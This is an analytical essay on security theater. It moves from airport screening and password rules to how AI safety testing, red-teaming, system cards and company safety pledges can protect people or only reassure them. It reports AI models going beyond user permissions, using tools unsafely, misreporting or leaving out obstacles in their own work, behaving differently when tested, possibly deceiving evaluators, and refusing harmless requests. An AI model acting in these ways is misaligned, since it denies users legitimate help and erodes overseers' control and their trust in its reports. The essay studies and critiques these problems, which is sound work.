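It follows that a new attack, or even an idea for one, can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify removing one. Herley compares this to a ratchet. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should improve as people find counterexamples, as Popper thought scientific theories should. Looking for counterexamples is a good way to find out that a defense is insufficient, but on Herley's argument it can't show that a measure is unnecessary.

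Measures that each offer some protection can eventually become impossible to follow together. Using a different password for each account, for example, protects one account from a breach at another. But someone with 100 accounts who follows the advice to make every password strong, random and different has to remember 100 passwords of 40 bits each, or 4,000 bits, plus another 525 bits to remember which password goes with which account. Herley calculates that this is like memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi.

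There is also no good way to decide which measures matter most. Herley cites a survey of 231 computer security experts who disagreed widely about the importance of common advice. In slides for a talk, Herley recalls a dispute over whether websites should hide passwords as people type them. Schneier took a side in June 2009. A week later, after a fierce argument among bloggers, he wrote that he had probably been wrong.

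Herley's remedy is to state in advance when a measure should make a visible difference. A company that makes staff change their passwords every 90 days could predict that, among accounts with leaked passwords, those with a recent password change will be taken over less often. If the company finds enough leaked passwords and sees no difference, it has a reason to drop the rule. If nobody can name a condition under which the rule would help, its supporters have no evidence for it.

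Covert tests create such a condition on purpose, just as a crew can practice lowering the lifeboats without sinking the ship.

Herley's argument implies that people who want to keep a security measure should have to show that it helps, because critics can never prove that it is unnecessary. The argument doesn't show that any particular measure is useless, and he is careful to say so about password rules. Evidence of a benefit matters most for measures that require repeated effort or expense. A company builds a new encryption method into its software once, but its staff have to think of a new password every time a rule requires one.

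### What a quiet record proves

The absence of attacks is weaker evidence that a measure works than it seems, but officials often cite it. For example, TSA administrator David Cummins said "We have kept the skies safe" in CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient*, published 25 years after the September 11 attacks.

Suppose a country has a 2 percent chance of a major attack each year without a certain measure, and a 1 percent chance if the measure works. The chance of getting through 20 years without an attack is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, if the measure does nothing, and 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, if it works. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

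(0.99/0.98)²⁰ ≈ 1.2

Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the measure works at about 55 percent. The ratio would take about 295 quiet years to reach 20, and by then the attackers, the aircraft and the measure would all have changed.

A long record without attacks can rule out much higher rates. If the chance of an attack were 20 percent each year, the chance of going 20 years without one would be only about 1 percent. So the record is good evidence that successful attacks are uncommon, but it doesn't show why. Terrorists may be few, the police may catch them before they reach the airport, or the checkpoint may deter them.

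### Tests by people who want to win

A defense that works on people who cooperate can fail against someone who tries to defeat it. The Japanese cryptographer Tsutomu Matsumoto and his students fooled fingerprint readers with gelatin fingers made from about $10 worth of supplies, after manufacturers had claimed for years that fake fingers couldn't fool their products. In the May 2002 issue of *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier reports that the fingers worked about 80 percent of the time and that all 11 models Matsumoto tested were vulnerable. To make one version, they needed only a print left on glass.

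Schneier thought this was enough reason to scrap the fingerprint readers completely, but whether it is depends on the threat model. A bank vault needs a better lock, but a reader on an office supply closet will still stop employees who would take a box of pens and wouldn't cast a colleague's finger in gelatin. A successful attack shows that a defense can be beaten, but we need a threat model to judge whether the people it faces would beat it.

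Passing a test can also be misleading. The testers may be too friendly with the staff, as some of TSA's were, or may try only the methods the defense was built to stop. A manufacturer therefore learns very little from a test if it picks both the testers and the attacks.

The response to a failed test shows whether anyone uses the results. Brian Sullivan, a former special agent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told CBS News that five months before September 11, testers got everything they tried through the checkpoints that some of the hijackers later used. He said the government knew about the weaknesses. If his account is right, the test exposed the weaknesses it was meant to find but did not protect anyone.

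Some changes only look like a response. An agency that retrains its officers after every failed test can report that it acted each time, even if the next test goes just as badly. Doing nothing can be sensible. A cyclist who learns that bolt cutters will cut through her $15 lock may keep it because her bicycle is worth $60 and most thieves near her home don't carry bolt cutters.

### If nobody could see the measure

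The last question is whether the people in charge would still pay for a measure if passengers, voters, customers and auditors could no longer see it. A hospital would keep its backup generator, but an office manager might well drop the ID check if tenants and visitors couldn't tell the difference.

Schneier wrote in April 2002 that almost every company had a firewall, which filters traffic between its network and the internet, because auditors had started to demand one. He thought most companies had installed theirs so badly that they didn't work, while better products sold poorly. Owning a firewall was enough to pass the audit, but a company that wanted protection would also have checked the settings.

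This question is a better test of the sponsor's motive than of the measure's effect. A company that buys a firewall to satisfy an auditor still gets real protection if it sets the firewall up properly. A visible measure may also deter attackers, and agencies sometimes neglect hidden measures that work.

### Secrecy

Several of these questions are hard to answer when the defender keeps the details secret. Schneier's May 2002 essay starts from a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, that an encryption system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If the design has to stay secret too, the system is more fragile, because anyone who learns the design can break the system, and a design is harder to replace than a key.

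Airport security can't meet this standard. Schneier lists the cockpit door's design, the screening procedures and the bomb detectors' exact settings among its many secrets, and different groups of people know each one. Some defenses come closer. The police at Los Angeles airport could publish their method for choosing random checkpoints, as long as nobody learned the day's schedule in advance. The schedule works like a key because they draw a new one each time.

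Even a defense that would survive publication isn't always worth publishing. Schneier says publication helps if outside experts can find the flaws and other people on the same side can learn from them. Encryption meets both conditions, which is why he trusts published methods. He couldn't think of any encryption system developed in secret that proved free of flaws once the public saw it. Publishing the details of a missile's guidance system would help enemies but few friendly outsiders.

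Secrecy can protect a defense by keeping information from attackers, but it hides a failure when the information is kept from people who could fix it or hold someone responsible. The Department of Homeland Security hid a failure this way when it kept the shoe audit from TSA's leaders. A department spokesperson denied that Noem had ignored the findings, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder*.

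An outsider who can't see the evidence can still ask who has seen it, and whether independent testers can say publicly if the agency has fixed the problems they found. Price reported that at the hearing where Mullin defended the shoe policy, Representative Eli Crane called a classified briefing on it "very concerning". The public can't tell whether the evidence supports Mullin or Crane, but it can ask the inspector general whether his recommendations are still open.

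### Five measures compared

The table applies the questions to five measures. Phishing training includes the annual course and the pages employees see after clicking on a simulated email.

| | Cockpit doors | Shoe removal | Office ID checks | Phishing training | Hospital bracelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A hijacker who wants the controls | A bomb in a shoe | Rarely stated | An email that tricks an employee | Someone carrying a baby out of the ward |
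| Causal path | Strong while the door is locked | Works if an officer spots the bomb on the X-ray | Broken, because a license doesn't reveal intentions | Weak, because employees must remember the lesson and recognize the next email | Works if staff respond to the alarm |
| Marginal effect | Large, since little else protects the controls | Small overall, but larger if scanners can't check shoes | Close to zero without a list of expected visitors | 1.7 points fewer failures in one large trial | Unknown without comparing hospitals |
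| A result that would show failure | An intruder gets through a locked door | Testers do no better with their shoes on than off | Uninvited testers with valid IDs get in | Trained employees click as often as untrained ones | Staff miss a staged abduction |
| Tests by an adversary | Engineers can attack a door directly | Auditors tested checkpoints after the rule ended | Easy to arrange, since any licensed driver can try | Simulated emails, which may be easier than real ones | Easy to arrange with a doll |
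| Response to bad results | Slow, with a second barrier required only on new aircraft | Passengers still kept their shoes on in November 2026 | Usually no results to respond to | Depends on whether regulators accept the results | Usually no results to respond to |
| Kept if invisible | Yes | Only if it found enough bombs to justify the time | Probably not | The annual course probably wouldn't be | Perhaps not, since calming mothers is much of its value |

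The office ID check comes closest to pure theater, and the cockpit door is the clearest case of imperfect protection. Sullivan told CBS News that when the door is open, only a flight attendant's cart stands between the passengers and the cockpit. An FAA rule that took effect in August 2026 requires a second barrier on aircraft manufactured after 2025, but not on older ones. A locked door also can't help if the attacker is one of the pilots. Neither gap makes the door theater, because a hijacker who has to wait for it to open has far fewer chances than one who can walk in at any time.

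The bracelet is harder to classify. In his 2007 essay, Schneier wrote that we know how well bracelets reduce abductions, but the hospital figures discussed earlier don't separate the bracelets' effect from that of staff education. A hospital could have a stranger try to carry a doll with a bracelet past the ward door, which would show in an afternoon whether the alarm sounds and whether anyone comes.

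### The gap behind the shoe rule

Shoe removal does badly on several of these questions, but it may still have covered a real gap.

Suppose the X-ray catches 20 percent of bombs hidden in shoes when passengers take their shoes off. If the body scanner also catches 20 percent when passengers keep them on, ending the shoe-removal rule doesn't reduce protection against this attack. If the scanner can't detect bombs in shoes, ending the rule lowers the chance of catching one from 20 percent to zero. A passenger in line couldn't tell the two cases apart. While shoes went through the X-ray, a scanner with this flaw did no harm, so nobody had much reason to look for the flaw.

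Herley's asymmetry explains the form of the dispute. No observation can refute the claim that flying is unsafe unless passengers remove their shoes, and the people who kept the rule for 19 years never had to make a testable claim. Noem claimed that the remaining layers were enough without the rule. A test could refute that, and according to press accounts the auditors' tests did. Anyone who removes a measure on the same grounds also makes a testable claim.

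The department could have run covert tests with shoes on before Noem ended the rule. According to The Daily Beast, the inspector general said that her office had known of the problem since August 26, 2025, seven weeks after the change. A few weeks of testing would have delayed a popular announcement only slightly, and if the scanners had failed, she could have kept the rule until better ones arrived.

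## When AI safety testing protects and when it only reassures

Before an AI company releases a major model, it tests whether the model will help people do harm or cause harm itself. Some tests are evaluations, which are set tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Others are red-teaming, in which people or other AI models probe the new model as an adversary would. The company then publishes some of its findings in a document called a system card. Customers and regulators can rarely repeat the tests, so they depend on the company's account.

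Like covert tests at airports, these tests reduce risk only if someone fixes the flaws they find. The share of the risk that a test removes is roughly

e = t·a·f

where t is the chance that the test exposes a dangerous flaw, a is the chance that the company acts on the result, and f is the share of the harm that its action prevents. If a test exposes 60 percent of such flaws, the company acts on half of those and each repair prevents half the harm, the test removes 15 percent of the risk. If t, a or f is close to zero, the test only reassures.

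In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". They studied six exercises, which covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. They also classified 104 research papers. Their study shows how a test can go wrong at each step, but it can't show how common any practice is, because they found the six exercises through news stories and public reports.

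### Choosing the harms and the testers

A company first has to decide which harms to test for. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), false statements, poor answers about health, deception of users and misbehavior in realistic work settings. A long list can still reassure without protecting if the company picks harms that are easy to test and leaves out the worst ones.

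A vague brief can have the same result. In the six exercises, companies more often asked testers to find "harmful" behavior in general than to investigate a specific danger, such as a threat to national security. They hoped this would lead testers to try many different things. In one exercise with a time limit, some testers instead kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

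Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks, where people disagree about what counts as harmful, as with hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with risks that everyone recognizes, such as leaking private information. Feffer and colleagues conclude that researchers put too much effort into disputed harms. But they also class bomb-making instructions as a disputed harm, since some people find them acceptable in some contexts, so the count is a poor guide to how serious the risks were.

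The researchers also disagreed about what an attacker could do. Some assumed he could only type prompts, while others let him tamper with the model's training data. A model can pass the first kind of test and fail the second, so a company that reports only that its model "passed red-teaming" hasn't said which kind of attacker the model withstood.

The next choice is who does the testing. The six exercises used handpicked experts, members of the public or other language models. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98 percent of respondents at leading AI companies agreed that outside red teams should test powerful models before release. But outsiders usually have no power to stop a release, so a company can satisfy nearly everyone by inviting them and then ignore what they find. A company's own staff may never recommend stopping a release because they have a conflict of interest.

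### Access, time and rare failures

Two of the six exercises continued for six or seven months before release, while members of the public got about 30 to 50 minutes for each task. Testing time matters because the worst failures may be rare. If a model gives dangerous help in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, a test of 50 conversations has a 95 percent chance of missing it (0.999⁵⁰). Testers would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the public has 10 million conversations a day with that model, it would give dangerous help about 10,000 times a day.

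People who want dangerous help can also keep trying after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, someone who tries 50 variations has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once, even though the model's 98 percent refusal rate looks good in a system card.

Which version of the model testers get also matters. Most have the same kind of access as a paying customer, though some experts get a version without safeguards. Testing that version shows what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards, but only testing the finished product shows whether the safeguards work.

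Even a test of the finished product may not cover how people later use the model. Developers often build a model into a larger system that can use tools and work through a task by itself. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety? (2026)* compared scientific research systems with the models inside them and found that some of the systems were less safe than their models. A laboratory that bought one of those less safe systems would not have learned about the added risk from the original model's test results.

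A safeguard's good test results are also irrelevant when it is switched off in use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without the filter meant to block help with biological weapons. The same setting turned off the logging, so reviewing the flagged conversations required going back to the raw transcripts.

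### What the score measures

In November 2026, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, which gives advice on testing based partly on its own experience. *Building strong safety evaluations* points out that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biologist Batalis suggests asking of any scientific result what the researchers measured and what claims that supports.

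A safety test that counts only refusals can reassure without protecting. A model that refuses to discuss suicide at all will score well on it, but may leave a person in crisis without comfort or directions to human help. Anthropic recommends counting needless refusals too, Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Feffer and colleagues mention one such refusal, by a model that wouldn't explain how to buy a can of Coke. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests and 100 legitimate ones. A model that refuses all 200 gets a perfect score if the company reports only the results for the harmful requests.

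Companies increasingly use AI models to judge the answers in safety tests, because people can't read them all. Anthropic cautions that such a judge may pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful and the judge catches every one, so the measured failure rate is 10 percent. The company then trains the model to add a warning to every answer, and the judge passes half of the harmful ones. The measured failure rate falls to 5 percent, although the model still gives 100 harmful answers. Anthropic's remedy is to check the judge against human experts.

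Small choices in a test's design, such as the order of the answer options or whether the questions are multiple-choice, can also change the score (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). If the questions were in a model's training data, the model may just reproduce the approved answers. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Many tests consist of a single question, but a user can work toward a harmful goal gradually. In an example from Anthropic, someone planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own, so testers have to judge the whole conversation. Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

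Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models against single-message attacks and against attacks that adapted over several messages. Depending on the model, the single-message attacks succeeded 2.19 to 64.91 percent of the time, and the adaptive attacks 7.89 to 88.30 percent. The models also ranked differently in the two tests, so a customer who relied on the single-message results could choose the wrong one. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in covert tests by GAO, the audit agency that reviewed TSA, four chatbots refused at first but then gave information that the agency judged viable for planning attacks.

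Models don't always refuse less often in longer tests. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models (2026)* compared how often eight models refused harmful tasks in short and long tests. The rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but four models refused more often in the long test and four in the short one. The tests also used different prompts and tools, so the comparison was not controlled. Cisco may have found a larger problem because its attacker adapted to the models' answers, whereas the long test followed models as they worked through a task.

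Anthropic suggests having one AI model play the user so that the conversation can develop differently each time. This can fail if the model won't play its part. In an experiment in *MIMESIS (2026)*, Claude Opus 5 was supposed to play a person another model was trying to persuade, but it refused on all 672 turns. If nobody had checked for refusals, the other model might have seemed harmless because it had nobody to persuade.

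Better testing can also create new risks, because testers sometimes switch off safeguards to see how a model behaves without them. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access. The company benefits from appearing to take testing seriously, but its advice is more credible because it also gives readers reasons to doubt the company's past scores.

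### Release and publication

All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied found harmful or risky behavior, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Instead, the companies proposed or made repairs, often without giving details. Releasing a repaired model may be sensible, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether the repairs were sufficient. They knew that t was above zero but knew little about a or f.

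Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behavior. In one of these, Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models with them. Companies have good reason to withhold instructions that an attacker could copy. That reason doesn't apply to the cost of testing, which none of them fully disclosed, or to a list of the harms they didn't test for. Such a list would help customers judge whether the tests covered their intended use.

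A longer safety report doesn't necessarily provide better evidence. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist wrote that the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 left him with an "eerie feeling" that a deceptive model would have produced the same results. He doubted that the model was deceptive, but said that little of his confidence came from the card.

His complaint is about the strength of the evidence. Suppose a trustworthy model has a 95 percent chance of passing a set of tests and a deceptive one has an 80 percent chance. A reader who first thought there was a 10 percent chance that the model was deceptive should lower that to 8.6 percent after it passes. If only 5 percent of deceptive models could pass, the chance would fall to about 0.6 percent. A company could estimate the pass rate for deceptive models by training some models to deceive and checking how many its tests catch,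 though these models may be easier to catch than one that learned to deceive on its own.

### Security theater or a useful tool

Feffer and colleagues wrote that treating red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk would "verge on security theater". After reading comments from companies and others to a US standards agency, they concluded that public discussion of red-teaming did more to calm regulators than to give them a concrete solution.

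But they also thought the tests were necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, and accepted that companies might be using them effectively in private. In every case, red-teaming found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They objected mainly to what people claimed red-teaming could do. To make those claims easier to check, they wrote questions for companies to answer about each exercise, such as which attacker it simulates and who is responsible for fixing the problems it finds.

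Spelda and Stritecky, two political scientists from Prague, argue in *Security practices in AI development* (2025) that companies promise more safety than their tools can guarantee and fill the gap with routines that manage people's unease. In their view, these routines support commercial development and help make safety claims acceptable to the public and regulators.

Even ordinary software can have too many possible paths to test them all. A program with 40 yes-or-no branches can have up to 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, paths. At a million tests a second, checking them all would take about 13 days. With 60 branches, it would take more than 36,000 years. Testers therefore have to infer how the program behaves from a sample, and a language model accepts far more varied inputs. Even a model that passes its tests may not stay safe. Researchers have undone a model's safety training by training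 it further on fewer than 100 examples.

Testing can't guarantee safety, but neither can a lock or a checkpoint. Red-teaming that finds a tenth of the dangerous flaws is still useful if the company fixes the ones it finds. It becomes theater if the company tells the public it has found nearly all the dangerous flaws, or if it never makes the fixes.

Practice has changed since these critiques. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier tests treated models as chatbots that answer questions. OpenAI's September 2026 system card has separate sections on multi-message jailbreaks and on behavior in realistic work environments, and it includes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, has published step-by-step guidance for outside testers.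 Anthropic has begun giving one outside group access to its information similar to what an employee has.

In February 2026, Anthropic also set itself a goal that it could fail to meet. It said it would build an internal method that found at least as many serious ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April 20. This is better evidence than a count of hours spent testing, although Anthropic made the comparison itself. A better search for flaws also raises only t, so its benefit still depends on the repairs.

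### Safetywashing

A company can also mislead people with accurate scores if the tests measure something other than safety. Safetywashing means presenting work as safety progress when it adds little or no safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) on which a model would score higher simply by becoming more capable.

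They began with the scores of dozens of models on ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into a single capability score for each model, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. Then they calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked that score. The table illustrates this with five imaginary models and two imaginary safety tests, where rank 5 is the best.

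| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test A | Rank on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Fifth | 5 | 4 | 2 |

One common measure of the relationship is the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd²/(n·(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the ranks match exactly and −1 if they are reversed. For test A, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9. For test B, they add up to 26 and ρ is −0.3. A company could improve its result on test A just by building a more capable model, but on test B that probably wouldn't help.

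Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks resembled test A, including TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The link with capability was weaker on others, such as tests for bias. More capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge, because they knew more about how to build weapons. The researchers recommended that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report how closely its scores track capability.

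Customers could discount a company's safety claims if they knew how closely safety benchmark scores track capability. Suppose that, on past models, each extra point of capability came with 0.7 points on a safety benchmark. If a new model gains 10 points of capability and 8 on the safety benchmark, the company could have expected 7 of those 8 points without doing any safety work.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores closely track capability. A model that knows more medicine may recommend fewer dangerous doses, which benefits patients even if no one counts the improvement as safety work. The correlation can also mislead. If companies do the most safety training on their most capable models, the effects of that training will look like a by-product of capability. Checking for the correlation is therefore more useful for exposing doubtful claims of progress than for deciding which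 models are safe.

Capability and safety don't always rise together. The study of scientific research systems found losses of safety both in systems that had improved at answering difficult science questions and in systems that had become worse at it. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer, and has to test for safety separately.

### Whether behavior is the right thing to test

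Liron Shapira, who runs the online show *Doom Debates*, thinks that even good behavioral tests miss the main problem. Shapira argues in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble* that AI companies practice "safety through psychoanalysis". In Shapira's account, they put a model into invented situations, learn its personality quirks and assume that these will help them predict the behavior of much more powerful models.

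He compares today's models to early computers built from vacuum tubes, whose behavior depended on the details of their parts. Modern computers are so reliable that nobody needs to think about transistors to predict what a program will do. He expects AI to mature the same way. Once a system is far better than people at steering events toward a goal, he thinks its quirks will disappear and only the goal will matter. He thinks the real problem is working out what a superintelligent system that does what we want would look like, and he says researchers have made very little progress on it.

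Shapira grants that studying behavior can help predict the next couple of generations of AI. On his view, then, behavioral tests may protect people from today's models but falsely reassure them about superintelligence.

Companies that run such tests don't claim to have solved this problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation and calls tests proxies. The company also watches models at work and uses other AI systems to search for misbehavior. It has caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. In one study, models that scored better on a test also tended to behave better in actual use, so the test was useful for comparing them.

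This is good evidence that tests can predict the behavior of current models, but Shapira's argument is about a much larger jump in ability. OpenAI acknowledges that evidence justifying confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

His conclusion depends mostly on the comparison with computers, and a reader replied that arguing from premises would make a stronger case. The comparison can also support testing, because a reliable computer can still run faulty programs, and programmers find many of the faults by watching what the programs do. It is unclear whether people would find a superintelligent system's faults early enough to correct them, and if the first serious failure were irreversible, finding it in use would be too late.

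### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). None of the six exercises in the 2024 study had ended this way.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, and that it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal's report didn't name the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

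Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. The two changes may be related, since a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also exceed the limits its user has set. A test that rewarded only finished work would have counted the added persistence as an improvement.

OpenAI presumably lost some sales and publicity by canceling the launch the day before its annual developer conference, though it kept the underlying model for later versions and customers could still use the previous Astra. If the tests had been only for show, the company could have reported the model's strengths and released it anyway. But OpenAI was under scrutiny after its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, so releasing a model that exceeded its permissions could have brought it heavy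 blame. Even if fear of blame influenced the decision, canceling kept the public from using a model that had failed its tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the two-month gap as time to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI also changed which high-risk requests the model refuses, after tests showed that it had become easier to jailbreak.

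GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may report more accurately than GPT-6.1 did, or OpenAI may have decided that the model's other improvements made up for the fault. If OpenAI had published its release tests and passing scores in advance, outsiders could tell whether the model had improved enough or the company had lowered its standards.

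## AI companies' safety policies, pledges and audits

If an AI company publishes its passing scores before it tests a model, outsiders can see whether it lowers them later. Whether that restrains the company depends on what it would lose. Suppose it gains T by breaking a promise, outsiders have a chance x of noticing, and it loses P if they do. It then has a financial reason to keep the promise only if

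x·P > T

Suppose a company would lose $500 million in profit by delaying a model to keep a safety promise. If outsiders have a 20 percent chance of noticing a breach, and the scandal would cost the company $1 billion, then breaking the promise has an expected cost of $200 million and leaves the company $300 million ahead. If an auditor raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent, the expected cost would rise to $800 million, and the company would do better to delay the model.

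A careless company expects to break its promises, so it will readily make any that it can break with little penalty. A promise can therefore be a credible signal of good intentions only if breaking it would bring a heavy penalty.

| Commitment | Example | Who can change it | What a breach costs | Is it a costly signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | A mission to benefit humanity | The company | Almost nothing, because a breach is hard to prove | No |
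| Policy the company can rewrite | A pledge to pause training | The company | Criticism, unless it rewrites the policy first | Rarely |
| Published threshold | A test score that rules out release | The company, but outsiders can see the change | Embarrassment | Only if outsiders can check the score |
| Outside audit | A yearly review of safeguards | The company, if it chooses the auditor | Lost trust among customers and investors | Yes, if the auditor is independent and can publish |
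| Legal duty | The audits Illinois will require from 2028 | Legislators | Whatever penalty the law sets | Supporting the law can be, but obeying it isn't |

Because even careless companies have to obey a law, obeying it is weak evidence of a company's intentions, but the law can protect people whatever those intentions are.

Even a precise promise can be easy to break if nobody can check it. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to research on controlling very capable AI. It dissolved the team responsible within a year and later deleted the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint. Outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI used its computers, so they were very unlikely to detect a broken promise.

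### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer halt work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

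Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it more fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next levels within two years. The old policy would then have required the company to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, from government-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, and he thought some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity.

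He also doubted that a pause would alarm governments into acting, because a company may be unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people build weapons. More than nine months later, after a randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

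Karnofsky argued that the pledge put pressure on Anthropic's judgment, because the policy would force a very expensive pause if staff found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

This complicates the ranking by cost. Attaching heavier consequences to crossing a threshold helps only if someone outside the company decides when a model has crossed it. When the company decides, a larger T gives it more reason to interpret the evidence in its own favor. Anthropic responded by removing the automatic consequence. It could instead have let an outsider apply the threshold, although that wouldn't have answered Karnofsky's objection to one company pausing alone.

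The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned their pause pledges, some on the ground that competitors might not pause. The reviewers called the weakening of these pledges a "moving goalpost", and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety policies across the industry.

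The old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because Anthropic could always revise it. Karnofsky grants that the company gave a misleading impression of being bound by it. He also believes the policy got many busy teams to work on making Anthropic's models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons, which he doesn't think they would have done without a publicly declared goal. A promise with a modest penalty for breaking it can therefore change what a company does, at least when the goal is achievable.

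The new policy relies on goals of that kind. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety projects and regular reports on risk, and Karnofsky expects the prospect of embarrassment and poor performance reviews to keep staff working toward the goals. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on its data retention. It removed a third goal in October, after outperforming its bug bounty program at finding ways around its weapons filters. Meeting achievable goals shows that the company follows through, but it doesn't show that the goals are enough to make its models safe.

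Anthropic has also kept changing its rules. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February 24 and July 8. One of them let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers, which makes the reports more credible. Later, the company's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for help with new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold as evidence comes in can be sensible, but outsiders have to compare versions to learn whether it became stricter.

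Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. So the policy still has some effect, even without the pledge to pause.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed.

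These are sensible measures. Many of TSA's covert tests were useless because nobody had to fix the problems they found, and the board committee addresses that weakness. But the one-page accord names no common auditor and no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards themselves.

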